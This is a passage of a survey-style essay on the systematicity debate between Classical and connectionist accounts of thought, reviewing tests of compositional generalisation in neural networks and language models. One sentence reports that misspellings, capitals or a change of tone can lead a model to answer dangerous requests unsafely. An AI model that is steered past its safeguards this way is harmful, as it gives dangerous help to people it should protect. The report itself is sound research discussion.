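People's inferences also depend on what they are reasoning about. In a task devised by Peter Wason, people see four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. They must say which cards to turn over to check that every card with a vowel has an even number on its other side. The right answer is the vowel and the odd number, but most people overlook the odd number. They do much better when the rule is that anyone drinking beer must be old enough. They then readily check what the underage person is drinking. If the two problems have the same logical form, this is hard to reconcile with Fodor and Pylyshyn's claim that people who can draw one inference of a given type can generally draw the others.

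Classicists reply by distinguishing competence, which is what someone is able to do, from performance, which is what they do on a particular occasion. Goodale and Mascarenhas point out that a bad experience with someone called Bill might affect how a person responds to a sentence about Bill. This would not mean the person's ability to understand sentences has a gap. Another reply to the card results is that the problems differ in form, because one is to check whether a rule is true and the other is to check whether people are obeying it. That may be right, but it carries the same risk as splitting the kinds of words, since we could explain away any exception by finding a difference in form.

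The distinction between competence and performance is more convincing when we can observe an ability that people sometimes fail to use. Phillips and Wilson describe an experiment in which people learned which coloured shape went with each pair of letters. One letter determined the colour and the other the shape, so people who noticed this could work out pairs they had never seen. The sets contained 9, 16, 25 or 36 pairs, and people saw the correct answers for about half of each set. People who began with the largest set did better than chance on new pairs from every set, while those who began with the smallest did so only on the larger sets.

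The people who started small probably had the same ability as the others, so the result supports the distinction. It also shows how hard human systematicity is to measure. In *Are feedforward and recurrent networks systematic?*, Phillips says that experimenters have little control over people's background knowledge and strategies, and suggests looking for the least that people can reliably do.

Connectionists can also distinguish competence from performance, but they need evidence that a network has an ability it sometimes fails to use. Goodale and Mascarenhas deny that the distinction excuses the failures they found in one recent network.

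### Explanations from outside the architecture

Gomila, Travieso and Lobo propose that thought gets its systematicity from language. On their view, thoughts get their contents from sentences, so the patterns among sentences reappear among thoughts. Aizawa objects that this doesn't explain why the ability to think one thought depends on the ability to think a related one. The number of sentences someone can understand also grows very quickly as they learn more words, and it is unclear how thought could keep up unless it had some way of combining parts. This is a good reason to think that thought has its own way of combining parts, though it need not be a Classical one.

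The world is structured as well. An animal that sees squares above triangles will often see triangles above squares, so it has reason to learn to recognise both. Such learning could account for many pairs of abilities, including some in animals without language, but it works less well for situations nobody has encountered. People can understand the idea of a rabbit chasing a Ferrari without having seen it happen.

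Learning might fill these gaps by carrying over to new cases. As Goodale and Mascarenhas report, the cognitive scientists Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni suggest that children may become systematic by practising many tasks that require it. But a network's design affects what it can learn from practice. Phillips trained networks to reproduce ordered pairs of items, with one item never appearing second during training. A network with separate units for the two positions cannot be expected to reproduce that item in second place, because training gives it no information about how to set the relevant weights. A network that received the items one after the other, through the same units, succeeded 76% of the time after 50 training pairs and every time after 200. Phillips still concludes that neither kind of network is systematic in general. The comparison suggests that learning can produce some systematicity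 if the design lets different positions share weights, so the result is not due to training alone.

Evolution might have favoured such a design because it saves resources. In a simple calculation that Phillips and Wilson describe, reusing a common component uses fewer resources than storing abilities separately once there are more than two related abilities. The saving grows with the number of abilities, which would explain why gaps are rare in large families of thoughts, and why a tourist who needs only a few phrases might memorise them as a list. The saving is much the same whether the mind combines symbols or binds vectors to roles.

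## If vectors act like symbols, are they an alternative or an implementation?

Suppose a network represents "John loves Mary" by binding the vectors for John and Mary to roles, and its processes respond to those roles. Fodor and Pylyshyn would say that this network implements a Classical mind and so doesn't rival the Classical view. Goodale and Mascarenhas read them as advising connectionists to stop trying to provide a theory at the cognitive level. Some critics accept the word "implementation" but deny that it has this consequence, while others deny that the word fits.

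### Does the implementation matter to psychology?

Chater and Oaksford agree with Fodor and Pylyshyn that connectionism is a theory of implementation. But they reject the assumption that the psychological level is autonomous, that is, that psychologists can specify it fully without mentioning what it runs on. They doubt that the mind is like a program in PROLOG, a language based on logic, which a programmer can understand without knowing anything about the computer.

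Everyone agrees that hardware affects speed, reliability and the results of damage, but they disagree about whether an account of thinking can leave these effects out. Some connectionists estimated that, because neurons are slow, a mental process lasting less than a second has time for only about a hundred steps in sequence. One way to add two numbers is to keep taking 1 from the second and adding it to the first until the second reaches zero. Adding a million to a million this way takes a million rounds, yet most people can do the sum in under a second. The speed of neurons therefore rules out the hypothesis that people add this way. Chater and Oaksford accept that the limit may be well above a hundred steps, but even a limit of ten thousand would exclude this method.

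Damage is another example. Fodor and Pylyshyn had replied that a Classical machine could also survive damage if it spread each memory over many physical locations. Chater and Oaksford compare this to keeping several copies of the same information, which doesn't help once damage reaches all of them. But if similar things have similar vectors, a damaged pattern for one fruit may end up close to the pattern for another, such as an apricot. The person then makes a mistake related in meaning to the right answer, and the arrangement of the vectors explains which mistake.

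Chater and Oaksford also discuss everyday inferences. Someone who sees Fred walk past the window at nine infers that he is going to buy a newspaper. The inference fails if it is Christmas Day, if a mugger is attacking Fred, or if he is already reading *The Times*. A Classical rule would have to list such exceptions, and the list seems endless. A general exception for "distracting situations" doesn't help much, because a road accident might stop Fred from buying his paper but not from getting to work. Chater and Oaksford see a better model in Hinton and colleagues' example of chimpanzees and onions, where the network's inference about gorillas is a default that contrary information can override without a list of exceptions. This is a toy example, as they admit, and similarity between apes is much simpler than the range of things that might happen to Fred.

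Fodor and Pylyshyn suggested that the rules people follow look imprecise because exact rules interact with continuously varying properties of the implementation. Chater and Oaksford reply that psychologists would then need to know about the implementation to predict which rule a person will apply. This is a good reply to the claim that implementation is irrelevant to psychology, but it does not offer an alternative to structured representations. Chater and Oaksford still expect explicit rules to explain some of what people do.

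### Implementing part of a mind

Chalmers argues that connectionism would lose little even if its account of compositionality turned out to implement the Classical one. He imagines two behaviourists, Fido and Pavlovian, arguing against the first cognitive psychologists. They say that conditioning is an established fact, so a cognitive theory of the mind that ignores it is defective, and one that explains it merely implements behaviourism.

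Chalmers thinks that Fodor and Pylyshyn mistakenly treat compositionality as if it were the whole mind, as the behaviourists did with conditioning. Compositionality seems relatively unimportant in perception, the control of movement, memory and judgments of similarity, so a network could implement a Classical account of sentences without implementing a Classical theory of these other abilities.

The parody succeeds against anyone who dismisses connectionism as a whole. But it doesn't settle whether the systematic parts of thought are Classical, and Fodor and Pylyshyn thought those parts were large. They expected even animal perception to be systematic, so perception may be more relevant to the dispute than Chalmers suggests.

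Chalmers says he would accept the charge of implementation if a network always had to extract "John" and "Mary" from a sentence code before doing anything else with it, because the network would then essentially be doing Classical processing. His own network for forming passives did not need this extraction step.

### A language of thought without parts side by side

Van Gelder, Fodor and McLaughlin disagreed about whether networks could explain systematicity, but they all assumed that complex symbols in a language of thought must physically contain their parts. Aydede rejects this assumption. Fodor and Pylyshyn define a Classical architecture by its structured representations and its processes sensitive to that structure, and Aydede points out that neither condition requires a representation's parts to lie side by side.

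Aydede compares the first condition to the rules of a simple logic. A logician can state that any two sentences have a conjunction, and that either sentence follows from it, without saying how to write conjunctions down. "P & Q" is one possible notation, but any other works as long as different sentences always have different codes and there is a procedure for recovering the parts. By this standard, a tensor product can have syntactic structure even if none of its numbers represents John alone.

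The second condition is harder to meet. If a network reliably transforms new sentences according to their form, some property of its vectors must carry information about that form and affect what the network does. Otherwise, Aydede writes, its success would be a miracle. This property has the same function as the shapes of symbols in an ordinary computer. He therefore concludes that networks that meet both conditions have a language of thought, though of a new and possibly very exciting kind. In 1997 he left open whether any network fully met the second condition. A compressed code has to make available, to the process that uses it, both the form of a sentence and the identity of every item, which gets harder as sentences get longer.

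Aydede does not call these networks implementations. In computer science, one system implements another when there is a precise and complete mapping between them, as when a compiler translates each PASCAL operation into simpler machine operations. Fodor and Pylyshyn's two conditions describe a large family of possible machines, rather than a particular machine that a network could implement in this way. A suitable network would be a member of that family.

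The arguments from systematicity and inference support only the two conditions, so Aydede seems right that they give no reason to require that the parts be side by side. But in 1988 Fodor and Pylyshyn also described constituent structure as a physical relation between brain states, so Aydede's proposal is better understood as a revision of their view than as what they had meant all along. The revised hypothesis is weaker, though it still excludes associationism and any theory on which thoughts have no structure. It also groups Smolensky's tensor products with the language of thought, although Fodor and McLaughlin had rejected them.

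### Symbols as an approximation

In 1988 Smolensky proposed that a symbolic description relates to a network as Newtonian mechanics relates to quantum mechanics, a comparison Rumelhart and McClelland also used. On this view, the symbolic description is a very good approximation of what the network does, whereas a PASCAL program specifies exactly what a working machine will do.

In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026), McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, including Smolensky, defend this position and call it limitivism. They hold that networks approach symbol systems in the limit but never quite become them. They contrast this with the eliminative view, that the success of networks lets psychologists do without symbols, and with Fodor and Pylyshyn's view that a successful network must implement a symbol system.

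Attention shows how this could happen. Suppose a network has to fill the agent role, and its scores are 2 for John and 1 for Mary. Turning these scores into shares gives John about 73%, so the result is a blend of the two. If training multiplies both scores by five, John's share rises to 99.3%, and if it multiplies them by ten, to 99.995%. The result can come as close as we like to John alone, but a trace of Mary always remains. McCoy and colleagues mention several candidates for the kind of limit involved, including sharper choices, more training, larger networks and less noise, but do not commit to one.

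The remaining differences might be just noise, but McCoy and colleagues think they may be useful, because they could let a network combine exact structure with the statistical and fuzzy aspects of language. If so, describing the network only in terms of symbols would leave out part of what makes it good at its task.

### Two mechanisms or one

Marcus has long argued for hybrid systems, which combine networks that learn from data with operations on explicit variables. A variable is a placeholder that can take any value, such as the x in "x loves y". He distinguishes how a system arises from how it works. He writes that "a learned hybrid is still a hybrid", so a network that learned to manipulate symbols would count as one.

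Marcus sorts systems into three groups: those with symbol manipulation built in, those that can learn it, and those that cannot. In 2022 he put the deep learning systems of the time in the last group, with some caveats. McCoy and colleagues' results suggest that some networks belong in the second group, at least for the tasks they studied. Marcus thinks people may be born with some machinery for manipulating symbols, partly because built-in structure makes learning more efficient. His example is LeCun's own convolutional networks, whose wiring constrains how they learn.

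The hybrid view is clearest when it describes two mechanisms, such as a network that recognises objects and a separate program that reasons about them. But Marcus counts any system that uses both symbols and neural networks as a hybrid. By that standard, a single network that had learned to bind fillers to roles might also qualify, which would make hybrids hard to distinguish from implementations.

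Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum defend the language of thought in *The best game in town* (2022), using research on vision, automatic thinking, infants and animals. In all these areas they find abstract, symbolic and compositional codes, with properties such as discrete constituents, logical operators and role-filler independence (an item stays the same whichever role it occupies). Some commentators replied that human thinking fits these properties poorly. The response to them, *The language-of-thought hypothesis as a working hypothesis in cognitive science* (2023), accepts that many specific empirical questions remain for the next decade and beyond.

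This evidence is valuable because it doesn't depend on the argument from systematicity. But role-filler independence doesn't favour sentences over tensor products, since a tensor network also uses the same vector for John in every role.

### Concepts as vectors

In *Why concepts are (probably) vectors*, Piantadosi, Muller and colleagues (2024) argue that vectors with perhaps thousands or millions of dimensions can support the many things people do with concepts. These include judging how similar things are, giving definitions, understanding relations and forming categories on the spot, such as things to take from home in a fire. Piantadosi and colleagues cite language models and the vector symbolic architectures that Plate and others developed as evidence that vectors can also handle compositional structure.

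A vector means nothing by itself on this view. Its meaning comes from its relations to other vectors and from what the system does with it. Piantadosi and colleagues illustrate this with a computer that has only whole numbers and represents a fraction as a pair. To add two pairs, it follows the rule

(a, b) + (c, d) = (ad + cb, bd).

One half plus one third becomes (1, 2) + (1, 3) = (3 + 2, 6) = (5, 6), or five sixths. The first number in a pair is the numerator only because of how the rules for adding and multiplying use it.

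Piantadosi and colleagues place their theory at Marr's level of representations and procedures, not hardware, and say that it isn't opposed to symbolic theories. This makes the theory broad, but it also excludes very little. If vectors can encode any symbolic system, a mind could use vectors and still be Classical.

The operations on the vectors therefore matter more than the vectors. Piantadosi and colleagues suggest, for example, that binding "cause" to its arguments could be as simple as adding vectors. But a sum can't record which event was the cause unless the vectors already include each event's role.

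Goodale and Mascarenhas criticise a closely related claim, Piantadosi's view that networks provide the best current theories of natural language. They reply that networks have explained systematicity only with strong constraints on their architecture. The same objection applies to the vector theory of concepts, because a space of vectors does not guarantee any particular way of binding them.

### Symbols in the problem, networks in the procedure

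*Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, by Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), assigns symbols and networks to different levels of analysis. At what Marr called the computational level, symbolic systems such as grammar and logic describe the problem a mind has to solve. Networks describe the representations and procedures that approximately solve it.

Griffiths and colleagues use Marr's example of a bird. Aerodynamics explains why wings can produce lift, while a description of the feathers, muscles and bones explains how the bird flies. In the same way, logic might define which conclusions are correct without describing how anyone reaches them. They warn that people easily confuse these two uses of logic. Someone who reasons correctly may seem to be applying logical rules to symbols, but a network that approximates the rules could behave in much the same way.

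They base their case partly on behavioural evidence that networks now combine familiar elements in new ways. They don't claim that these networks match human cognition, and they accept that further evidence might show that the networks implement symbolic systems. They conclude that people's ability to combine ideas and produce new ones is no longer enough to show that human thinking uses symbols.

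McCoy and colleagues dispute part of this division, although McCoy is an author of both papers. They agree that symbolic systems matter in the data that train a network, but argue that symbols also matter in its internal processing. If a network's vectors contain roles and fillers that affect its answers, symbols help to describe how the network solves the problem as well as the problem itself.

Goodale and Mascarenhas criticise one of the main pieces of support for the division, a network that Lake and Baroni trained on many small language tasks so that it could learn new ones from a few examples. They repeat Fodor and Pylyshyn's point that systematic behaviour does not explain systematicity. Griffiths and colleagues could answer that the training explains it, because every network they discuss learned from data that symbolic systems had produced. But they count natural language among those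 systems, and people produced it, so this answer would not explain how human minds came to create something so systematic.

### Tests that could separate the positions

Aydede's view is compatible with almost any result, as long as the network's processes respond to structure. The other positions lead to different expectations.

| Position | Is the symbolic description exact? | Do details of the vectors predict errors and response times? | Do similar fillers disturb operations on roles? |
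|---|---|---|---|
| The network implements a Classical system | Yes, apart from breakdowns | Only response times and breakdowns | No |
| Symbols approximate the network | Nearly | Yes | To some extent |
| Symbols describe only the problem | For correct answers, but not for the steps | Yes | Probably |
| A separate part manipulates symbols | Yes, within that part | Mainly outside that part | Not within that part |

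McCoy and colleagues fitted explicit tensor products to the vectors inside language models, then used the fitted products to edit those vectors. They tested 31 kinds of edit in GPT-OSS-20b, such as moving "clever" from one noun to another, and on average the model's answer changed as predicted in 90.3% of cases. They take the failures as evidence that the model is only approximately symbolic. But edits could also fail because the researchers chose slightly wrong roles or estimated the vectors imprecisely.

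Another of their results is harder to explain in this way. They trained a separate network to reconstruct a sentence from the model's vector for the full stop at its end. Although this network had trained only on the original vectors, its accuracy was 71% with those from the model's middle layer and 96% with the tensor products fitted to them. If the tensor products were just a poor fit, they should have made the task harder. McCoy and colleagues infer that the tensor products have exactly the structure that the original vectors have only roughly. This is good evidence about the information in the vectors, but it doesn't show that the language model would work better with the tensor products.

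Griffiths and colleagues want researchers to compare people with networks on mistakes, response times and uncertainty as well as accuracy. Piantadosi and colleagues give the example that people are quicker to accept that a robin is a bird than that a goose is. A vector theory can explain this if the vector for "robin" is closer to the vector for "bird" than the vector for "goose" is. People also treat some even numbers as more typical than others, although "even number" has a strict definition.

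A Classical theorist could add a typicality score to each symbol, or say that some symbols take longer to find. For a fair test, researchers would need to fix the vectors in advance, perhaps from judgments of similarity, and use them to predict results in a different task. Wrong conclusions would be more informative than slow responses, because Fodor and Pylyshyn can attribute speed to the implementation. But if the arrangement of the vectors determines which conclusion a person draws, the Classical description leaves out something a theory of thinking needs.

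**Similar fillers.** In a Classical system, a rule that finds the agent of a sentence works equally well whoever the agent and patient are, but in a network it may not. Suppose all the fillers have vectors of length 1, and the two role vectors overlap enough that unbinding the agent returns the agent's vector plus half of the patient's. The network then chooses the person whose vector has the highest dot product with the result. Suppose also that John's vector has a dot product of 0.8 with Jack's and 0 with Mary's.

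| Agent and patient | Score for the agent | Score for the patient | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| John and Jack | 1.4 | 1.3 | 0.1 |
| John and Mary | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The network chooses John both times, but a little noise could make it choose Jack in the first case. If the role vectors were at right angles, the margins would rise to 0.2 and 1.0, so the similar pair would still be easier to confuse.

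Some operations on vectors don't have this weakness. The network that turned "x loves y" into "y loves x" by reversing the sign of one column worked equally well for all fillers, because it never had to identify a person. So finding no effect of similarity would not rule out vectors.

An experiment with people would need pairs that are equally plausible in both roles, since anyone can guess who did what in a sentence about a surgeon and a piano. It would also need to check that people had read both names correctly, because a Classical mind could confuse "John" with "Jack" before processing the sentence. If people remembered both names but mixed up their roles more often when the two people were similar, the Classical theorist would have to explain why a rule that depends only on form was affected by who the people were.

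## What networks do when tested on new combinations

Large language models can write a grammatical sentence about almost anything, but this doesn't establish that they can handle new combinations. Their training text is so large that a sentence that looks new may closely resemble something in it. Some researchers avoid this problem by giving language models rules that hardly any text could contain. Others train small networks on artificial languages, so that they know exactly which combinations each network was trained on.

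### Invented rules and reversed roles

Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, described fictional languages to models in plain English, without examples, and asked for text that followed the descriptions. The languages had rare or unheard-of features, so a model that relied on common word patterns would often go wrong. For each rule, they collected 50 outputs from each of GPT-4o, OLMo, Llama and two settings of Qwen. At least one model clearly followed every rule, and some translations matched the answer key exactly.

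This is good evidence against the view that language models only recombine surface patterns from their training text. It is weaker evidence of systematicity, because a model that follows a rule in some outputs may still break it in others. Zimmerman and colleagues claim only to have shown that such rule-following exists. Much stronger models than the ones they tested were available by late 2026.

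Language models have had more trouble reversing a relation. A model trained on the fact that Alice's husband is Bob, for example, may fail to answer who Bob's wife is. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) describes an experiment with 100 such pairs of names. A model trained only in one direction answered none of the reversed questions correctly. Its accuracy rose to nearly 50% when the training also included questions such as "Who is the wife of Alice's husband?", to which the answer is Alice.

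*The Riddle Riddle* (2026) cites earlier failures of this kind as a sign that models store associations instead of logical relations. The failures are evidence of weak inference, since a person who believes that Alice's husband is Bob can normally work out who Bob's wife is. But they don't show the kind of gap that Fodor and Pylyshyn described, because a model might fail to recall who Bob's wife is and still understand the sentence "Bob's wife is Alice" when it reads it. People's recall also depends on direction, which is why the alphabet is harder to say backwards.

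*ROLECUE* (2026) tests roles more directly. A model receives a picture of one person acting on another, and a sentence in one of six languages that mentions either the agent or the patient first. In English, the patient-first sentences are passives, such as "The person in blue is pushed by the person in red". A model that always takes the first person mentioned to be the agent gets these sentences wrong. The test also includes questions about the picture alone and the sentence alone, which helps separate trouble with roles from trouble with seeing.

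### Learning to jump

SCAN is the best-known test with an artificial language. Lake and Baroni (2017) used it in *Generalization without Systematicity* to revive Fodor and Pylyshyn's 1988 challenge for modern networks. SCAN has 20,910 commands made from 13 words, and the network must translate each command into a sequence of actions, so "jump thrice" becomes JUMP JUMP JUMP. Lake and Baroni trained many recurrent networks, which read a command one word at a time, and tested them on different kinds of new commands.

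| New commands in the test | Best average score |
|---|---|
| A random fifth of all commands | 99.8% |
| Commands that need 24 to 48 actions, after training on up to 22 | 20.8% |
| Combinations with "turn left", after training on "turn left" alone | 90.3% |
| Combinations with "jump", after training on "jump" alone | 1.2% |

The networks did well with "turn left" because other commands, such as "walk left", also include turning left. In training, jumping occurred only with the bare command "jump". In one network's vectors, "run" and "look" had a cosine of 0.73, but the command closest to "jump" had a cosine of only 0.15. The network couldn't apply what it had learned about "run" to "jump" because nothing in its training had made their vectors similar.

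One could object that the network had no way to know that "jump" was the same sort of word as "run". Niklasson and van Gelder had given their new symbol a category label that supplied this information. To address the objection, Lake and Baroni added some combinations with "jump" to the training. With eight of them, the network got 38.3% of the others right, and with 32 it got 88.4%. The network could generalise, but it needed many more examples than someone who understood what "twice" means.

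*Jump to better conclusions* (2018) replied that SCAN does not necessarily test for strong generalisation. According to *Compositionality decomposed* (2019), a follow-up by Lake and Baroni's group tested networks on new arrangements of familiar words, such as "jump around right", and again found that the networks did not learn compositionally.

### Practice on 100,000 small languages

Six years later, Lake and Baroni changed the training and used a standard transformer in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023). In their new task, invented words stood for coloured discs or for functions that rearrange and repeat discs. The table shows one version of the language.

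| Instruction | Output |
|---|---|
| dax | red |
| wif | green |
| lug | blue |
| dax fep | red red red |
| wif blicket dax | green red green |
| dax kiki lug | blue red |

"Fep" repeats the colour before it three times. "Blicket" puts the colour before it on both sides of the colour after it. "Kiki" swaps what comes before and after it. To follow "wif blicket dax kiki lug", a learner must work out that "wif blicket dax" means green red green, and then put blue in front of it, which gives blue green red green.

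Lake and Baroni trained the network on 100,000 small languages of this kind, each with four colour words, three function words and randomly generated rules. The network received a set of examples and a question as one string, and had to produce the discs for the question. Memorising that "dax" means red did not help, because "dax" could mean something else in the next language. After training, Lake and Baroni fixed the weights, so the network had to work out any further language from the examples in its input. They call the method meta-learning for compositionality.

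They also gave the task to people, whereas earlier arguments about human systematicity had relied mostly on thought experiments. Twenty-five people saw 14 examples and answered ten questions. The examples stayed on the screen so that no one had to memorize them.

| | People | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 80.7% | 82.4% |
| Correct answers that were longer than any example | 72.5% | 77.8% |
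| Share of errors with one disc for each word | 24.4% | 56.3% |

The network's figures come from sampling its answers according to the probabilities it gave them. When it always chose its most probable answer, the network from the best training run got every question right. Lake and Baroni concluded that "we successfully address Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge", because an ordinary network had become as systematic as people without any built-in symbolic machinery.

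The network's errors are less impressive than its correct answers, because Lake and Baroni had included human-like mistakes in its training, at about the rate people made them. They also tested a symbolic model that had the right rules but sometimes made the kinds of mistakes people make. It predicted people's answers to these ten questions about as well as the network did. The network had a clear advantage only in a second task, in which 29 other people guessed the meanings of instructions without seeing any examples. For that task, it had been trained on some participants' guesses before predicting the rest.

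On SCAN, a simpler version of the method cut the error rate for combinations with "jump" from 99.27% to 0.22%. But the network still failed on every command that needed a longer sequence of actions than those in training. Lake and Baroni accept that such practice does not prepare a network for forms of generalisation it has not practised. They treat the failure on long sequences as a problem of productivity, separate from systematicity.

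### Changing the question

Goodale and Mascarenhas retested the network that Lake and Baroni had described as perfectly systematic. They kept the same language and examples and changed only the question, generating 100 random questions and trying each with every assignment of words to colours. The network answered 51 of the questions correctly under every assignment, 24 under only some, and 25 under none.

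The network often failed on a question that differed by one word from questions it had answered correctly. If we call the functions "surround", "after" and "thrice", it had correctly answered questions of the form "yellow surround yellow after yellow thrice", where yellow is a colour whose word the examples show only on its own. The changed question was "red surround yellow after yellow thrice", and the answer should be three yellows followed by red, yellow, red. The network gave the right answer for 1,993 of 4,320 assignments of words and colours, or 46%.

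The network's success also depended on which colour appeared only on its own in the examples. Lake suggested in correspondence that Goodale and Mascarenhas shuffle the order of the examples, in case the fixed order was the cause.

| Colour shown only on its own | Fixed order | Shuffled order |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow | 16% | 41% |
| Pink | 38% | 67% |
| Purple | 50% | 69% |
| Red | 54% | 76% |
| Blue | 56% | 60% |
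| Green | 62% | 73% |

Shuffling raised the overall score from 46% to 64%, or from 70% to 86% if a second possible reading of the instruction also counts as correct. So the fixed order understates the network's ability, especially since it was trained on shuffled examples. But neither colour nor order should matter to a system that applies a rule by its form, and both still made a large difference. This counts against the idea that the network exactly implements a Classical system.

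Goodale and Mascarenhas then replaced "thrice" with other numbers of repetitions. All the rules in training had produced between two and eight discs. The network could learn to repeat an item any number of times within that range, though less reliably as the number grew. It could not learn to repeat an item once or nine times, and it failed even to reproduce examples of those rules that it could have copied from its input string.

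Lake and Baroni could fairly reply that their method is not guaranteed to work outside the range of practice, but Goodale and Mascarenhas also found a failure within that range. They trained a new network without any rules of length four, and it could not reliably apply such rules, although it had practised with shorter and longer ones. A person who has learned to repeat something three or five times would hardly find four times a new problem. Another network, trained with all lengths from two to eight equally common, struggled to generalise at all.

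### Right about the parts, wrong about the whole

Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025) examined how new the 2023 test languages were in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*. They found that, if the particular words and colours are ignored, 179 of the 200 languages that Lake and Baroni had set aside for checking the network used a combination of function rules that also occurred in training. They also found a few languages in which the network did badly. In the worst, it got only 41% of the answers right, partly because it confused a word for repeating twice with a word for repeating three times.

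Some of the same researchers took part in a more careful follow-up study, *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks* (Willkomm, Woydt and colleagues, 2026). The team trained its own copy of the 2023 transformer, which scored 95.2% on those 200 languages. But most of the questions were short, and about three quarters used no more than one function. Accuracy fell from 98.4% on two-word questions to 64.5% on eight-word questions, even though all these lengths were within the training range.

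They also gave the network two rules that both take an item on each side. "Swap" reverses the two items, and "keep" leaves them in order. The examples showed each rule and both ways of combining them, and the network could reproduce every example. It correctly answered every question that used "swap" three times. It failed every question that used "swap", "keep" and "swap" in that order, at least when "swap" came first in the hidden list of rules that determines how to group the words. About 80% of its answers to these questions would have been correct for three swaps.

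Willkomm and colleagues split each question into an inner and an outer part, and replaced the inner part with its correct result when they posed the outer one. The network answered both parts correctly in 98.8% of cases. Its failure on the full questions is much closer to the gaps Fodor and Pylyshyn described than a failure on long sequences is, because the network had been trained on each rule and on questions of the same length.

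Another of their experiments helps to explain such failures. The network scored 95% on unfamiliar rules that paired familiar parts in a new way. Scores usually fell below 50% when a rule had a feature that no training rule had, such as a function word in a new position, even though the examples demonstrated the rule just as often. In one language, the examples together implied that "dax" meant blue followed by yellow. The network reproduced every example but, given "dax" alone, produced a single disc, because every colour word in its training had stood for one disc. Willkomm and colleagues conclude that the network fits new symbols into structures from its training and does not infer the rules.

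Nobody knows how people would do on these new questions. Goodale and Mascarenhas strongly suspect that people would do better than the network, and Willkomm and colleagues say that human performance on their rule tests is unknown. People got about a fifth of the original answers wrong, so they would probably also do worse on longer questions. It seems less likely that a person would answer both halves of a question correctly and then nearly always answer the whole question as if it contained a different word.

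Lake and Baroni's task also specifies which operations the learner must combine, and in what order. Qi, Ye and Bian (2026) removed this help in *What Do Current Systematic Generalization Tasks Miss?* Their networks were given two grids of digits and had to find a series of moves, such as shifting a row or rotating a block, that would turn the first into the second. The largest network solved 79.6% of ordinary new problems, but only 55.3% of problems in which the moves partly cancelled or hid one another. It solved 15.8% of the longest of these. When Qi and colleagues gave the network every move except the last, it scored about as well as on ordinary problems.

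These results show that a network can fail to find a combination that it is able to carry out. Finding the right moves also requires search, and people who fully understand each move may fail at that too. The results are therefore better evidence about problem-solving than about which thoughts a mind can have.

### Evidence on the other side

Griffiths and colleagues, including Lake, think the behavioural case for networks has become strong. They point out that large language models can write a Shakespearean poem proving that there are infinitely many primes, a combination unlikely to have occurred in training. About 67% of the sentences generated by GPT-2, a much older model, had a grammatical structure that appeared nowhere in its training text. They say that talking to a language model doesn't remind one of the piecemeal minds that worried Fodor and Pylyshyn.

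Griffiths and colleagues admit that this last observation is anecdotal. They also note that misspellings, capital letters or a change of tone can lead a model to respond unsafely to a dangerous request, and that image generators sometimes give a property to the wrong object, a failure of binding. They agree that new designs alone do not produce systematic networks, even when the training data are perfectly systematic. They give much of the credit to scale and to practice of the kind in the 2023 study, and judge that the gap between networks and people remains but is "smaller than ever before".

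Comparing networks' mistakes with people's is fair in principle. If people make the same mistakes, those mistakes are a poor reason to deny that networks resemble minds. For example, both people and language models judge the logic of an argument less accurately when its conclusion conflicts with what they know about the world. But language models learn from trillions of words, whereas a person needs perhaps 10 to 100 million, so similar performance does not suggest that the two learn in the same way.

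Practice also helps with non-verbal material. *Compositional-ARC* (Mondorf, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used coloured shapes on a grid. In one puzzle, an object might rotate because of its shape, move right because of its colour, and grow to the left because of a certain neighbour. The network saw examples of each change alone and in pairs, then had to apply all three together. A small network trained by Lake and Baroni's method got 78% right, or 87% on average over four ways of dividing the data. Its training did not include the particular combinations of changes used in the test.

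Removing the examples of pairs cut average accuracy from 87% to 21%, whereas removing the single changes cut it only to 75%. Someone who understood each change separately would need less help to combine them. So the network had learned something useful about combining changes, but it still depended heavily on seeing combinations nearly as complex as the one it had to produce.

The general language models GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and o3-mini all scored below 3% on the same puzzles, although o3-mini solved 64% when it saw examples of the full combination. These models are now old, and scores on similar puzzles have since risen quickly. In the ARC-AGI-2 test, a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. In May 2025, François Chollet and colleagues reported in *ARC-AGI-2* that OpenAI's o3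 scored 3%. In November 2026, ARC Prize, which runs the test, verified a score of 95.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

Systems built on networks can now learn an unfamiliar rule from a few examples. It is unclear how much of this success comes from the vectors, because such systems can also write down symbols and use them.

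### Written steps and programs

Many language models write out intermediate steps before they answer. These steps are strings of words, so they have literal constituents, and the model can reuse any of those words later.

Willkomm and colleagues' network failed when it had to apply two rules at once, but succeeded when it was given the result of the inner part and had to deal only with the outer part. If it could have written down its own result for the inner part and continued from there, it would probably have answered most of the questions it got wrong, because it would have faced several familiar steps instead of one unfamiliar combination.

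A model that writes out its reasoning must still respond to structure, since it has to divide the problem correctly and notice which earlier words matter. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) gives an example with a deeply nested sentence about five people. A photographer seats a police officer, the officer photographs a teacher, the teacher reads a mailman his rights, the mailman lectures a waiter, and the waiter delivers mail. But the sentence starts with the waiter and names all five people before it reaches the first of these verbs. The question was who read the mailman his rights, which most people would need a pencil to work out. The answer is the teacher, but in one attempt a model reasoned at length in writing and concluded that the sentence didn't contain the answer.

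Fodor and Pylyshyn held that people who do better with a pencil have the relevant knowledge and lack only memory. A defender of networks could say the same of a model that does better when it writes out its steps. This is plausible if the model fails only because the problem is long. It is less convincing for the alternating rules, because the network answered equally long questions that used a single rule.

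A network can leave more of the work to a computer by writing a program. Suppose it is given a few examples of the nine-fold rule and writes a program that repeats any item n times, with n set to nine. The computer that runs the program can handle yellow as well as green, and one repetition as well as nine, because it is a Classical machine and is guaranteed to apply the program in the same way to every item. The network still has to find the right program, which may be the hardest part.

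Other systems include symbols by design. *Compositional Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026) describes a solver for ARC puzzles that first divides each grid into objects and gives a language model hints from a small library of visual patterns. The solver then narrows down the candidate answers using agreement among them. A good score for such a solver supports the hybrid view that Marcus favours at least as much as it supports the view that vectors are enough.

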